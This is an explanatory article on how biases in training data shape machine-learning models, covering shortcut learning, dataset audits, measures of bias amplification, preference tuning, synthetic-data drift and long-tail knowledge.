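# Training data bias in machine learning: how it reaches a model's behaviour, and how far changing the data changes generalisation

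## What training data determine and what they leave open

Training data bias is a systematic mismatch between the examples a machine-learning model learns from and the situations in which people later use it. During training, the model gets its rules for recognising a face or answering a question from these examples rather than from engineers, so imbalances or gaps in the examples can affect its behaviour. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) cite an automated passport-photo checker in New Zealand that rejected an Asian man's picture because it classified his eyes as closed. They suggest that the system may have learned from too few pictures of Asian men.

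However, training examples never fully determine the rule a model learns, because many rules can give the same outputs for all of those examples but different outputs for a new input. The rule also depends on the learner (the model's design and training procedure), so anyone who wants to correct a model by changing its data has to take the learner into account too.

### Fitting a rule to examples

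In the simplest case a training example is a pair: an input x, such as a photograph, and the desired output y, such as the word "cow". The model is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training searches for weights that bring the outputs of f close to the desired ones, which Hellström and colleagues write as a minimisation:

f* = arg min L(f) over all f in Ω, where L(f) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

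Ω is the set of functions the learner can choose from, and the loss L adds up the mismatches. Other losses are common; a language model's, for example, grows when the model gives low probability to the text that comes next. Each of these losses sums over only the training examples, so a function's behaviour on other inputs doesn't affect its loss.

The training distribution consists of the kinds of example in the training set and their proportions. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that same distribution, even if it is new to the model, and out-of-distribution if it differs in some identifiable way, such as coming from another country or another camera. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, taken by camera traps (fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes). They then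 tested it on new pictures from those locations and on pictures from nine others. It misclassified 19% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41% at the unfamiliar ones. The overall mix of species was similar, so a change in the animals probably does not explain the difference. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error at unfamiliar locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones.

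### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

The camera-trap classifier was trained on a general collection of photographs before it was trained on wildlife pictures. Current language models go through more training stages, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six openly released models, documents them in detail. In pretraining, the first stage, the largest model learned to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. This stage supplied most of its knowledge. Midtraining continued the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents, reasoning, instructions and records of software agents at work.

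Post-training came last. In reinforcement learning, copies of the model attempted tasks in a sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcomes, and the training procedure adjusted the weights to favour whatever had succeeded. The developers trained five specialist models this way, merged them into one, and finished with supervised fine-tuning (further training on demonstrations of good answers). The methods and their order vary between developers. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes the general pattern as pretraining followed by some combination of supervised learning, preference optimisation (training on judgements of which answer is better) and reinforcement learning.

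A language model is trained on several data distributions in sequence, and its developers create much of that data. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining corpus are synthetic. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become the examples, and the developers choose the tasks and the scoring. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that most current methods of making models behave as people want, including learning from human feedback, work by changing the effective data distribution. This is a broad but useful sense of "data", because rewards shape the final model just as web pages do.

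### Three meanings of "bias"

In ordinary and legal language, bias means unfair judgement based on prejudice. News reports about sexist or racist software use the word in this sense.

In statistics, bias is a systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, contrasts it with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased, unlike one whose readings vary randomly around the right weight. A learner's statistical bias at an input x is its average prediction minus the true value, E[f̂(x)] − f(x), where the average is what would be obtained by repeating the training on many fresh samples of data.

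A model can be unfair even when it has no statistical error. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past lending decisions, and the bank used to refuse women whom it would have accepted as men. A model that reproduces those decisions perfectly has no error when measured against the bank's record, so it also reproduces the discrimination. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), a review of how researchers use the term, finds that much technical work treats bias as a property of data or algorithms and overlooks how it varies with the social setting. According to the review, statistical corrections can help but cannot address that setting.

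The third meaning is specific to machine learning and implies no criticism. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used "bias" to mean "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). This is now usually called inductive bias, and it includes whatever leads a learner to choose one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. A learner restricted to straight lines has an inductive bias, as does one that can draw any curve but tends towards smooth ones.

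Those two learners differ in the kind of bias they have. *How to Shift Bias* (Turney, 1996) uses a distinction between exclusive and preferential bias. A learner with an exclusive bias cannot adopt certain rules at all. A straight-line model, for example, cannot learn a curve however much data it is given. A learner with a preferential bias favours some rules but gives them up under enough contrary evidence, and the number of examples needed to overturn the preference measures its strength. Anyone who edits a dataset to change a model's behaviour assumes that the bias in the way is preferential and weak enough for the new data to overturn.

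### Skews and gaps

Datasets also have two kinds of fault, skews and gaps. A skew is a proportion or correlation in the training data that differs from the one wanted in use. A gap is a lack of coverage, and coverage is the extent to which the training data contain the cases, or parts of cases, that will arise in use. A set of street photographs in which 5% show night scenes is skewed if the model will be used at night half the time. If none of the photographs show night scenes, the set has a gap.

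Both terms describe a dataset in relation to its intended use. A text collection that is nine-tenths English has a skew if the product is a worldwide assistant, but perhaps none if it is a tool for checking English contracts. A skew can also exist without any mistake in collecting the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "historical bias" for cases where a variable depends on a sensitive characteristic but in principle should not. Its example is the difference in income between men and women, which even a perfectly accurate survey will contain.

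In the literature, "representation bias" often covers both wrong proportions and missing cases. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* applies the term to any data that do not represent the population, while *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) applies it to parts of the input space that do not appear in the data. A developer can make a rare case count for more by giving it a larger weight in the loss, but reweighting has no effect on a case that never occurs. For missing cases, the developer must find or create new examples, or rely on the model to generalise correctly from the data it has.

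A corpus can also cover two elements separately without covering their combination. It may contain thousands of sonnets and thousands of pages of tax law but no sonnet about tax law.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a model must learn from examples whether a mushroom is edible, using four yes/no features: a red cap, white gills, a ring on the stem and a strong smell. These features allow 2⁴ = 16 kinds of mushroom. A rule labels each kind "edible" or "not edible", so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

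An expert now labels 12 of the 16 mushrooms without error. Only 2⁴ = 16 rules are consistent with her labels, one for each way of classifying the other four mushrooms. Eight of these rules classify any given unseen mushroom as edible, and eight classify it as inedible. Her labels have eliminated 65,520 rules, but the remaining rules are split as evenly on each unseen mushroom as the full set was. Three more labels would still leave two rules, one classifying the last mushroom as edible and the other as inedible.

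Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state the general result in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k possible answers and m inputs observed, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the observations. At every unobserved input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those rules give each answer. The data therefore do not help a learner predict unseen cases unless it prefers some rules to others. This is essentially Mitchell's argument that a learner needs a bias to generalise.

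In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer generalised this count into theorems about learners, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. Whatever a learner guesses for the four unseen mushrooms, it gets all four right under one of the 16 surviving rules, three right under four of them, two under six, one under four and none under the last, for an average of two out of four. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a smaller version with bowls of oatmeal and then give the general statement. For yes/no problems, if all target functions (all possible true rules) are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on inputs outside its training set, the same as guessing by coin flip.

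Practitioners commonly choose among methods by cross-validation, holding back part of the data and keeping the method that predicts it best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that under the same assumption this practice has no advantage over "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method that predicts worst.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that all target functions are equally likely. Under that assumption, the next label is a fair coin toss whatever data one has seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that to assume this is to assume that learning is impossible, and they see no reason to grant it. Wolpert does not advocate the assumption either, but uses it as a tool. He argues that observing that the real world is more orderly than a series of coin tosses is not enough, and that one must also suppose that its order matches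 the learner.

Without the assumption, we can still draw the weaker conclusion that every learner that works from data alone does badly on some problem on which another learner does well. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives an argument of this type, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable method for predicting a string of 0s and 1s, we can build a string by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the method gave a probability of no more than one half. The resulting string follows a computable pattern that the method never learns.

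In practice learning often works, so the match that Wolpert asks for must exist to some degree. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence about its source. They show that the labels in many real datasets are highly compressible, which random labels almost never are, and that neural networks favour compressible patterns too. Networks designed for images generalised on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks rearranged as pictures, though such tables have no spatial structure. Even untrained language models, with random weights, gave higher probability to simpler number sequences. This preference for simple rules, known as simplicity bias, explains much of why networks generalise, but the simple rule a network learns may not be the one people wanted.

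### Cows, grass and sand

A classifier that must learn to recognise cows might have two cues, the shape of the animal and the presence of grass. Suppose the training photographs show only cows on grass and goats on sand. Two of the four combinations of shape and ground are then missing, so by the count above, 2² = 4 rules fit the data.

| Rule for answering "cow" | Cow on grass (in training) | Goat on sand (in training) | Cow on sand (unseen) | Goat on grass (unseen) |
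|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow shape | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grass | yes | no | no | yes |
| Cow shape and grass together | yes | no | no | no |
| Cow shape or grass | yes | no | yes | yes |

New examples help narrow down the candidate rules only if the rules disagree about how to classify them. A million more photographs of cows on grass and goats on sand would not change the table or improve the dataset's coverage, because all four rules classify them correctly. Correctly labelled photographs of cows on sand would rule out "grass" and "cow shape and grass". Ruling out "cow shape or grass" requires photographs of goats on grass.

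Real datasets usually include a few cows on beaches, which contradict the grass rule. But training minimises the total loss over all the examples, and a rule that fails on one cow in a thousand adds little to that total. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that detecting grass is a successful strategy when most cows in the data, though not all, are on grassland. A cue that predicts the answer in training but not reliably in use is called a shortcut. Adding counterexamples is the obvious remedy, though the number needed depends on how strongly the learner favours the shortcut.

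In an example of this failure from Beery and colleagues, a commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The example is old and comes from a handful of pictures, but newer systems still have the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models combining images and text that report objects absent from a picture, partly because those objects often appear with the same background in the training data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best of 15 such models answered only 37.1% of questions correctly on a test of 124 misleading correlations. The researchers built the test from mistakes that one leading model had already made, so the score is evidence that the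 shortcuts exist, but not good evidence of how often they matter in ordinary use.

Evidence also suggests that backgrounds are blamed for more errors than they cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined CLIP, a widely used family of models that match images to text, and traced only a small fraction of errors to the background. Most errors were confusions between similar categories, such as mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah. It also found correct answers that relied on the background, as when a model identified a water ouzel, a river bird, by the water around it. Whether an answer is right or wrong therefore doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut.

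Explaining why a model misses a cow on a beach, or predicting whether new photographs will help, therefore requires knowing what the data contain, especially whether they include cases on which the competing rules disagree. It also requires knowing which rule the learner tends to learn when several fit the data.

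## Measuring a skew in the data and predicting its effect on outputs

An auditor checking for skew first counts how often each value of an attribute, such as the sex of the person in a photograph, occurs overall, in each source, and with each label. The counts by label are easy to misread, because an imbalance among the pictures with one label may only reflect the same imbalance in the whole collection.

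In COCO, a widely used set of labelled photographs, ovens are associated with women, even though men account for 56% of the people pictured with an oven. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, point out that COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men would account for about 71% of the oven pictures if sex and ovens were unrelated. The general test is to compare the rate at which an attribute and a label occur together against the product of their separate rates. For men and ovens, the joint rate is 1.03% and the product is 1.29%.

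### How filters change a corpus

Developers filter web text heavily before training on it, and each filter can change the proportions in the data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines C4, a cleaned-up copy of a public web crawl, whose makers removed documents containing words from a list of "bad words". It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly mentions of a social group are associated with removal by the list. Documents mentioning the words "lesbian" or "gay" were among the most likely to be removed. Someone who counts only the finished corpus cannot tell whether such documents were already rare on the web or became rare through filtering, so an audit needs counts from before and after each step.

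Milder filters leave traces too. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, compared seven open corpora made from the same crawl by similar steps. They trained a small language model, with 160 million weights, to tell which corpus a passage came from. It was right 74.8% of the time on three similarly filtered corpora, where guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. When the choice was between C4 and FineWeb, it was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task.

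Layout explains part of this. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, bullet points and other formatting, accuracy on the C4 and FineWeb pair fell from 87% to 72%. Vocabulary explains some of the rest, since a method that used only word frequencies reached 63%. The corpora also differ in subject matter, and those with stricter quality filters contain far less advertising.

An earlier version of the paper called these differences "bias", but the current version calls them fingerprints because they need not concern social groups. They still affect how well a model predicts text from other datasets. A model trained only on C4 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 30.5 on new C4 passages and 54.8 on passages from DCLM-Baseline, another of the seven datasets. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline had a perplexity of 32.3 on the same DCLM-Baseline passages.

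### Hidden cues

A model's errors may come from a cue that nobody thought to count. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a set of skin pictures from two clinics, one of which mainly saw patients at high risk of cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic often laid a ruler beside the lesion. A model trained on these pictures could learn to associate rulers with cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports another case, in which a model produced 40% more false positives when a clinician had marked the skin.

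The tool in both news stories is G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built to find such cues before anyone trains a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, score each recorded attribute A on two scales. Its utility is the information it carries about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

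Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. The tool rescales the result so that an attribute that completely determines the label has a utility of 1. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions a documented case in which the scanner's identity predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly.

Detectability is how well a model could infer the attribute from the input. To estimate it, G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict A from the picture and measures how much its predictions reveal about the true A. If a disease changes how the skin looks, the predictor might recognise the disease and infer the attribute from that, so G-AUDIT trains one predictor on the malignant cases and another on the benign ones.

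Their results for a public collection of 25,331 skin pictures include these:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An attribute needs high scores on both measures to be a shortcut. Age helps predict malignancy but is hard to detect from the pictures. Skin colour is easier to detect but doesn't predict the label in this collection, so using it as a shortcut wouldn't help a model. The model could still do badly on dark skin if the collection contains too few examples. Image height's rank near the top is surprising, especially because the researchers resized every picture before the test. It is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic.

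An attribute can also affect a model's outputs through another attribute that correlates with it. Drenkow and colleagues audited hospital notes for stigmatising language and found that clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex on two of three tasks. But the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore treat these groups differently without encoding race or sex.

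To see how much harm utility scores of only 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial marker to the pictures, gave it a similar correlation with the label, and trained a model. When they tested the model on pictures where the marker indicated the wrong label, AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the marker was perfectly visible and its meaning reversed completely.

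There is better evidence that an audit can forecast real losses in accuracy. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* covers 13 clinical datasets with 207,487 patients. Ordinary testing overstated accuracy on outside data by 20% on average because of hidden cues. Estimates that accounted for the measured cues came within 4% of the actual accuracy on average. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the G-AUDIT method, detected nearly imperceptible artefacts in medical images, and its developers confirmed this by training hundreds of models.

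These audits only work on attributes that somebody has recorded. If the dataset doesn't note which pictures contain a ruler, G-AUDIT can't score rulers, though it may flag the clinic or the year instead. High scores on both scales also don't prove that an attribute is a shortcut, because it may be a symptom that a doctor would look at. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which it is.

### Copying the skew

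Suppose an audit finds that 70% of the training pictures of cooking show women. The share of women in the outputs could be 70%, 82% or nearly 100%, depending on how the model turns what it has learned into answers.

In the simplest case, the model copies the skew in its training data. A language model's loss on each token is the negative log of the probability it gave that token. Suppose "she" follows in 70% of otherwise identical contexts and "he" in 30%. If the model gives "she" probability q and "he" probability 1 − q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. A model that has learned this well and samples from its predicted probabilities will write "she" 70% of the time.

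Mansour and Heckel found that a language model's output also retains the distinguishing features of its training corpus. They generated 8,192 passages from each of three models, each trained on a different corpus, using a single starting token as the prompt. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the right one for 89.15% of the generated passages, compared with 89.76% of the original text. They also classified random output from two models trained on known mixtures of books, code, web pages and other sources. Each source's share of the output roughly matched its share of the mixture, except that the classifier confused two overlapping web sources.

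These were plain pretrained models with almost nothing in the prompt. With a longer prompt, the output depends on the share among similar contexts in the data, rather than the share in the whole corpus. A model trained on a corpus with equal numbers of men and women can still generate mostly female nurses if most of the nurses in that corpus are women.

### Picking the likeliest answer

Classifiers don't usually draw their answers at random. They give the most probable one. Suppose that 70% of the people cooking are women in use as well, and that 60% of the pictures are clear enough for the model to get the sex right. The other 40% are ambiguous, and men and women are equally likely to be hard to make out. The best guess for an ambiguous picture is then "woman", so the model labels all of them that way:

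- clear pictures labelled "woman": 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42
- ambiguous pictures labelled "woman": 0.40 × 1.00 = 0.40
- total: 0.82

Women make up 70% of the data and 82% of the outputs, an amplification of 12 percentage points. All the errors are on men, with the model mislabelling 40% of the men who cook as women.

Training for accuracy rewards always answering "woman" on the ambiguous pictures, because that answer is right 70% of the time. Answering "woman" for a random 70% of them would keep the overall share of "woman" answers at 70%, but it would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Overall accuracy would drop from 88% to about 83%.

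Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how large the effect is for an ideal classifier with two bell-shaped classes. Let p be the share of the commoner class and D the distance between the class averages, measured in units of their spread. The commoner class is then over-predicted by

B = 1 − p − (1 − p)·Φ(β + D/2) − p·Φ(β − D/2), with β = −(1/D)·log(p / (1 − p))

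where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.75 and the classes close together at D = 0.5, B comes to about 0.24, so the classifier gives the commoner answer about 99% of the time. No other classifier would be more accurate on such data. If p = 0.5, B is zero. To predict amplification from this cause one therefore needs two numbers, the skew and the difficulty of the task.

Generators can behave in the same way, depending on their settings. Most language models have a temperature setting, and lowering it makes likely words even more likely to be chosen. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word.

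### Putting a number on amplification

The cooking example has a real counterpart. In imSitu, a set of pictures labelled with actions and the people doing them, women were twice as likely as men to be the one cooking. A model trained on it made them five times as likely, according to Leino and colleagues, which takes the share from about 67% to 83%. The result comes from Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who also found more amplification in categories that were more skewed to begin with. Their measure is

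BiasAmp = (1/|T|) Σ y·Δ, where Δ = P(Â | T̂) − P(A | T)

The sum runs over every pair of a group A and a task label T, and |T| is the number of labels. Hats mark the model's predictions. The variable y is 1 if the group makes up more than its equal share of the examples with that label (more than half, when there are two groups) and 0 otherwise. In the cooking example, y is 1 for women, Δ is 0.82 − 0.70, and the measure is 0.12.

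Wang and Russakovsky found three faults in the measure. One is that it ignores base rates, so it treats ovens as a male object in COCO. When the model then linked ovens more strongly to women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias of 0.10. Another is that it counts only the groups positively associated with a label, so a model can stop predicting a label for a group that rarely has it and still score zero.

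The remaining fault is that the measure does not distinguish between predicting an object too often for one gender and predicting a gender too often near an object. In COCO, men made up 70% of the people pictured with keyboards and 83% in the model's predictions. The increase arose because the model labelled too many of the people near keyboards as men. It reported keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, so work on the keyboard detector would not have corrected the increase.

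Their corrected measure, directional bias amplification, is

BiasAmp→ = (1/(|A||T|)) Σ [ y·Δ − (1 − y)·Δ ]

where y is 1 if P(A, T) > P(A)·P(T), the oven test again. The difference Δ now comes in two versions:

- attribute to task: P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A), for instance how far the model over-reports cooking among women
- task to attribute: P(Â | T) − P(A | T), for instance how far it over-reports women among people cooking

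If women are half of the whole dataset, the cooking example scores 0.12 on the second version, because women are 12 points too common, men are 12 points too rare, and the formula averages the two gaps.

A simple adjustment can remove some amplification. The COCO model predicted "man" for 75.6% of people when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the model's cut-off for predicting "man" until the predicted share matched the true one, and Zhao and colleagues' measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The more elaborate correction in *Men Also Like Shopping* had reduced it only to 0.021.

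Results also vary from one training run to the next, even between models of equal accuracy, so one run is weak evidence. A score of zero means only that the model matches its baseline, and for text, somebody has to choose that baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a fill-in-the-blank language model choose pronouns for various occupations. The same answers showed an amplification of 0.137 compared with an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, and −0.125 compared with US employment figures.

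### When the group is easier to see than the class

So far the model has relied on the skew only when a picture was unclear. It may also do so because the group is easier to recognise than the class the model is supposed to identify. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues tested this in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), using groups they could control. They took standard collections of small pictures, split the categories at random into a positive and a negative class, and inverted some of the images, treating inverted and uninverted images as the two groups. They inverted positive images at a rate of ½ − ε and negative ones at ½ + ε, so at ε = 0.3, 20% of the positives and 80% of the negatives were inverted.

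At this setting, a model that used only inversion would be right 80% of the time, and it would classify every inverted image as negative, although only 80% of them are. The networks behaved roughly this way early in training, when they did very well on images that fitted the correlation and very badly on the exceptions, and amplification was at its highest. Amplification fell as the networks learned to recognise the pictured objects, then rose slowly towards the end of training.

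To check the explanation, Hall and colleagues had the network report whether an image was inverted and treated the pictured object as the group, reversing the original roles. Early in training, the outputs were now less skewed than the data instead of more skewed. They also blended two pictures, one showing the class and one the group, and varied how visible each was. The outputs were less skewed than the data when the class picture was more visible, and more skewed when the group picture was clearly more visible.

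Small networks amplified the skew considerably, presumably because they could learn only the easy cue. Amplification fell in mid-sized networks and rose again in the largest ones. Very small training sets produced little amplification, probably because the networks had not learned the skew at all. Beyond a certain training set size, adding more data reduced amplification. The setting that minimised amplification differed slightly from the one that maximised accuracy. These results come from small image networks with two classes, so the mechanism is more likely than the numbers to carry over to current models.

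Leino and colleagues found that a classifier can favour one class even when the labels are not skewed. They generated data with two equally common classes, a couple of strong cues and up to a few hundred weak ones. Nearly all the weak cues pointed towards the same class. Simple classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, gave the weak cues too much weight when there were only 100 to 1,000 examples. Each weak cue was overweighted only slightly, but together they shifted predictions towards the class with more of them. More data reduced the effect. In an image network that labelled faces "attractive", removing such features eliminated 95% of the bias in predictions without reducing accuracy.

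A later paper, *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024), uses "amplification" differently, to mean that the gap in error rates between two groups is wider when one model is trained on both than when each group has its own model. If the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14, the gap is 0.04. If the joint model has errors of 0.09 and 0.17, the gap is 0.08. The ratio of the second gap to the first is 2, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. For linear models and a simplified stand-in for neural networks, the paper derives formulas for these errors from the size of the model, the number of examples and the make-up of the groups. The theory predicts that amplification can occur even when the groups are the same size and no misleading correlation exists, that stopping training at the right moment can prevent it, and that some gaps remain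 however large the model is. The stand-in leaves out much of what real networks can learn, so the theory may miss other causes.

### Preference tuning narrows the outputs

Language models and many image generators also go through preference tuning, the part of post-training that favours outputs people rate highly. A common version turns the ratings into a numerical reward and maximises its average, minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best solution has a simple form:

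new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(reward of y / β)

If two outputs receive the same reward, tuning leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, but small differences in reward can have large effects. Suppose a generator shows women in 70% of its cooking pictures, and raters score those pictures 0.1 higher on the reward scale. With β = 0.1, the odds rise from 7:3 to about 6:1, which is 86% women. With β = 0.05, the share is about 95%. The raters may simply have a mild preference for familiar-looking pictures, without any view about who should cook. If the reward rises with the logarithm of the old probability, tuning has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that the change is built into the weights and applies to every prompt.

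This makes it harder to predict a finished assistant's outputs from counts of its pretraining data. Mansour and Heckel found that pretrained models given one token wrote random passages that reflected their training mixture, but assistants tended to reply with an offer of help. Preference tuning isn't solely responsible, because assistants also train on demonstrations. The practical solution is to sample from the finished model. A thousand replies to the same kind of request give an estimate of a share accurate to within about three percentage points, which is enough to detect a 12-point amplification easily.

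### Training on a model's outputs

Model-written text makes up a large part of some training sets, including K2-Horizon's, and models trained on it pick up habits of the model that wrote it. Mansour and Heckel fine-tuned a small assistant, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 30,000 replies by GPT-4o. A strong classifier could tell the two models apart 97.4% of the time before the fine-tuning and 79.8% of the time afterwards. Counting words in model-written text may not reveal what it passes on. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a bias against a social group can reach a new model through stories or code that never mention the group.

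How the skew changes over several rounds depends on whether the synthetic data replace the real data or add to them. Suppose an image generator shows women at the same rate as its training data in 60% of its cooking pictures and always shows a woman in the other 40%. If 70% of the real pictures it is trained on show women, 82% of its outputs will, as in the earlier example. The table shows the share of women in the outputs of later generations under three policies.

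| Generation | Only the last model's pictures | All earlier pictures kept, equal batches | Half original, half from the last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 89% | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | 87% |
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 92% | 87% |

Replacing the real pictures with the model's own removes men almost completely. Keeping all the pictures slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because the originals become a shrinking share of the data. Only a fixed share of real data stops the drift, and it does so at 87% women rather than 70%. A model that labels new photographs is safer than one that generates its own, because the clear pictures continue to include real men, which holds the model's outputs at 82% women.

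If each generation of a generator learns only from the previous one's output, chance in sampling reduces variety even when the generator has no tendency to favour the majority. A kind of picture that makes up 0.1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000, and a model trained only on that sample has no examples of it to learn from. Researchers call this progressive loss model collapse. Adding the new pictures to the old ones largely prevents the part of this loss caused by chance. The tenth batch is only a tenth of the accumulated data, so a chance shortage in it has little effect on the total, and the next model can still learn from the original examples.

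## Predicting what a model will get wrong when data are rare or missing

Even in data that contain no model output, a few people, places and objects appear in millions of documents, while most appear in only a handful. Predicting a model's errors requires knowing whether the data lack a fact or only a combination of familiar parts. A model can't work out where a poet was born if it has never read about her, but it may well be able to write a sonnet about tax law without having seen one, if it has read many sonnets and a lot of tax law.

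### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

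Both names have to appear in the same document. Among questions with fewer than five joint mentions, the number of documents about only one of the names, such as Dante or Florence, no longer predicted accuracy. Even the joint counts are rough, since only 33% of the 300 matched documents the researchers read contained the full answer, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Rare questions don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could see the relevant passage did best on them. In a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues deleted every matching document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus in all, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many matching documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model had already missed most of them.

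Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found the same pattern in 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate pictures. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data, and performance rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(number of examples)

Removing the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures did not eliminate the trend, so near-copies of test pictures don't explain it.

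Suppose b is 10 points and a model is right 40% of the time about facts with 1,000 examples each. Reaching 60% takes two tenfold increases, to 100,000 examples each. Doubling the data to 2,000 examples each adds only 10 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3 points. The formula predicts average accuracy over many facts, but it can't predict whether the model will get a particular one right.

A second web crawl won't fill the gaps either, because different crawls mostly lack the same information. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by how many relevant documents each of five corpora contained, and the five rankings correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.97.

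### Exceptions to the straight line

A straight line can't be the whole curve, since accuracy can't fall below zero or rise above 100%. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated system to check whether the references were real. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α·log₁₀ P + β·log₁₀ S + γ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

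P is the number of weights in the model, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. Together, P and S explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a family. In the formula, an increase in one can compensate for a decrease in the other. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic added about 0.08 to quality on a scale from 0 to 1, while a Llama model ten times as large gained about 0.22.

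The slope of the curve is β·q(1 − q), where q is the current quality, so it is steepest at q = 0.5 and flattens towards both ends. If an S-curve gains 10 points per tenfold increase in examples at its steepest, going from 40% to 60% takes about 100 times as many examples, as it does on the straight line. Going from 80% to 90% also takes about 100 times as many, whereas the straight line predicts ten times.

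The S-curve also suggests that an older forecast may be too high. Kandpal and colleagues fitted a straight line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people on questions with under 100 relevant documents. If those questions sit near the flat bottom of an S-curve, a line fitted there underestimates the improvement in larger models that reach the steep part.

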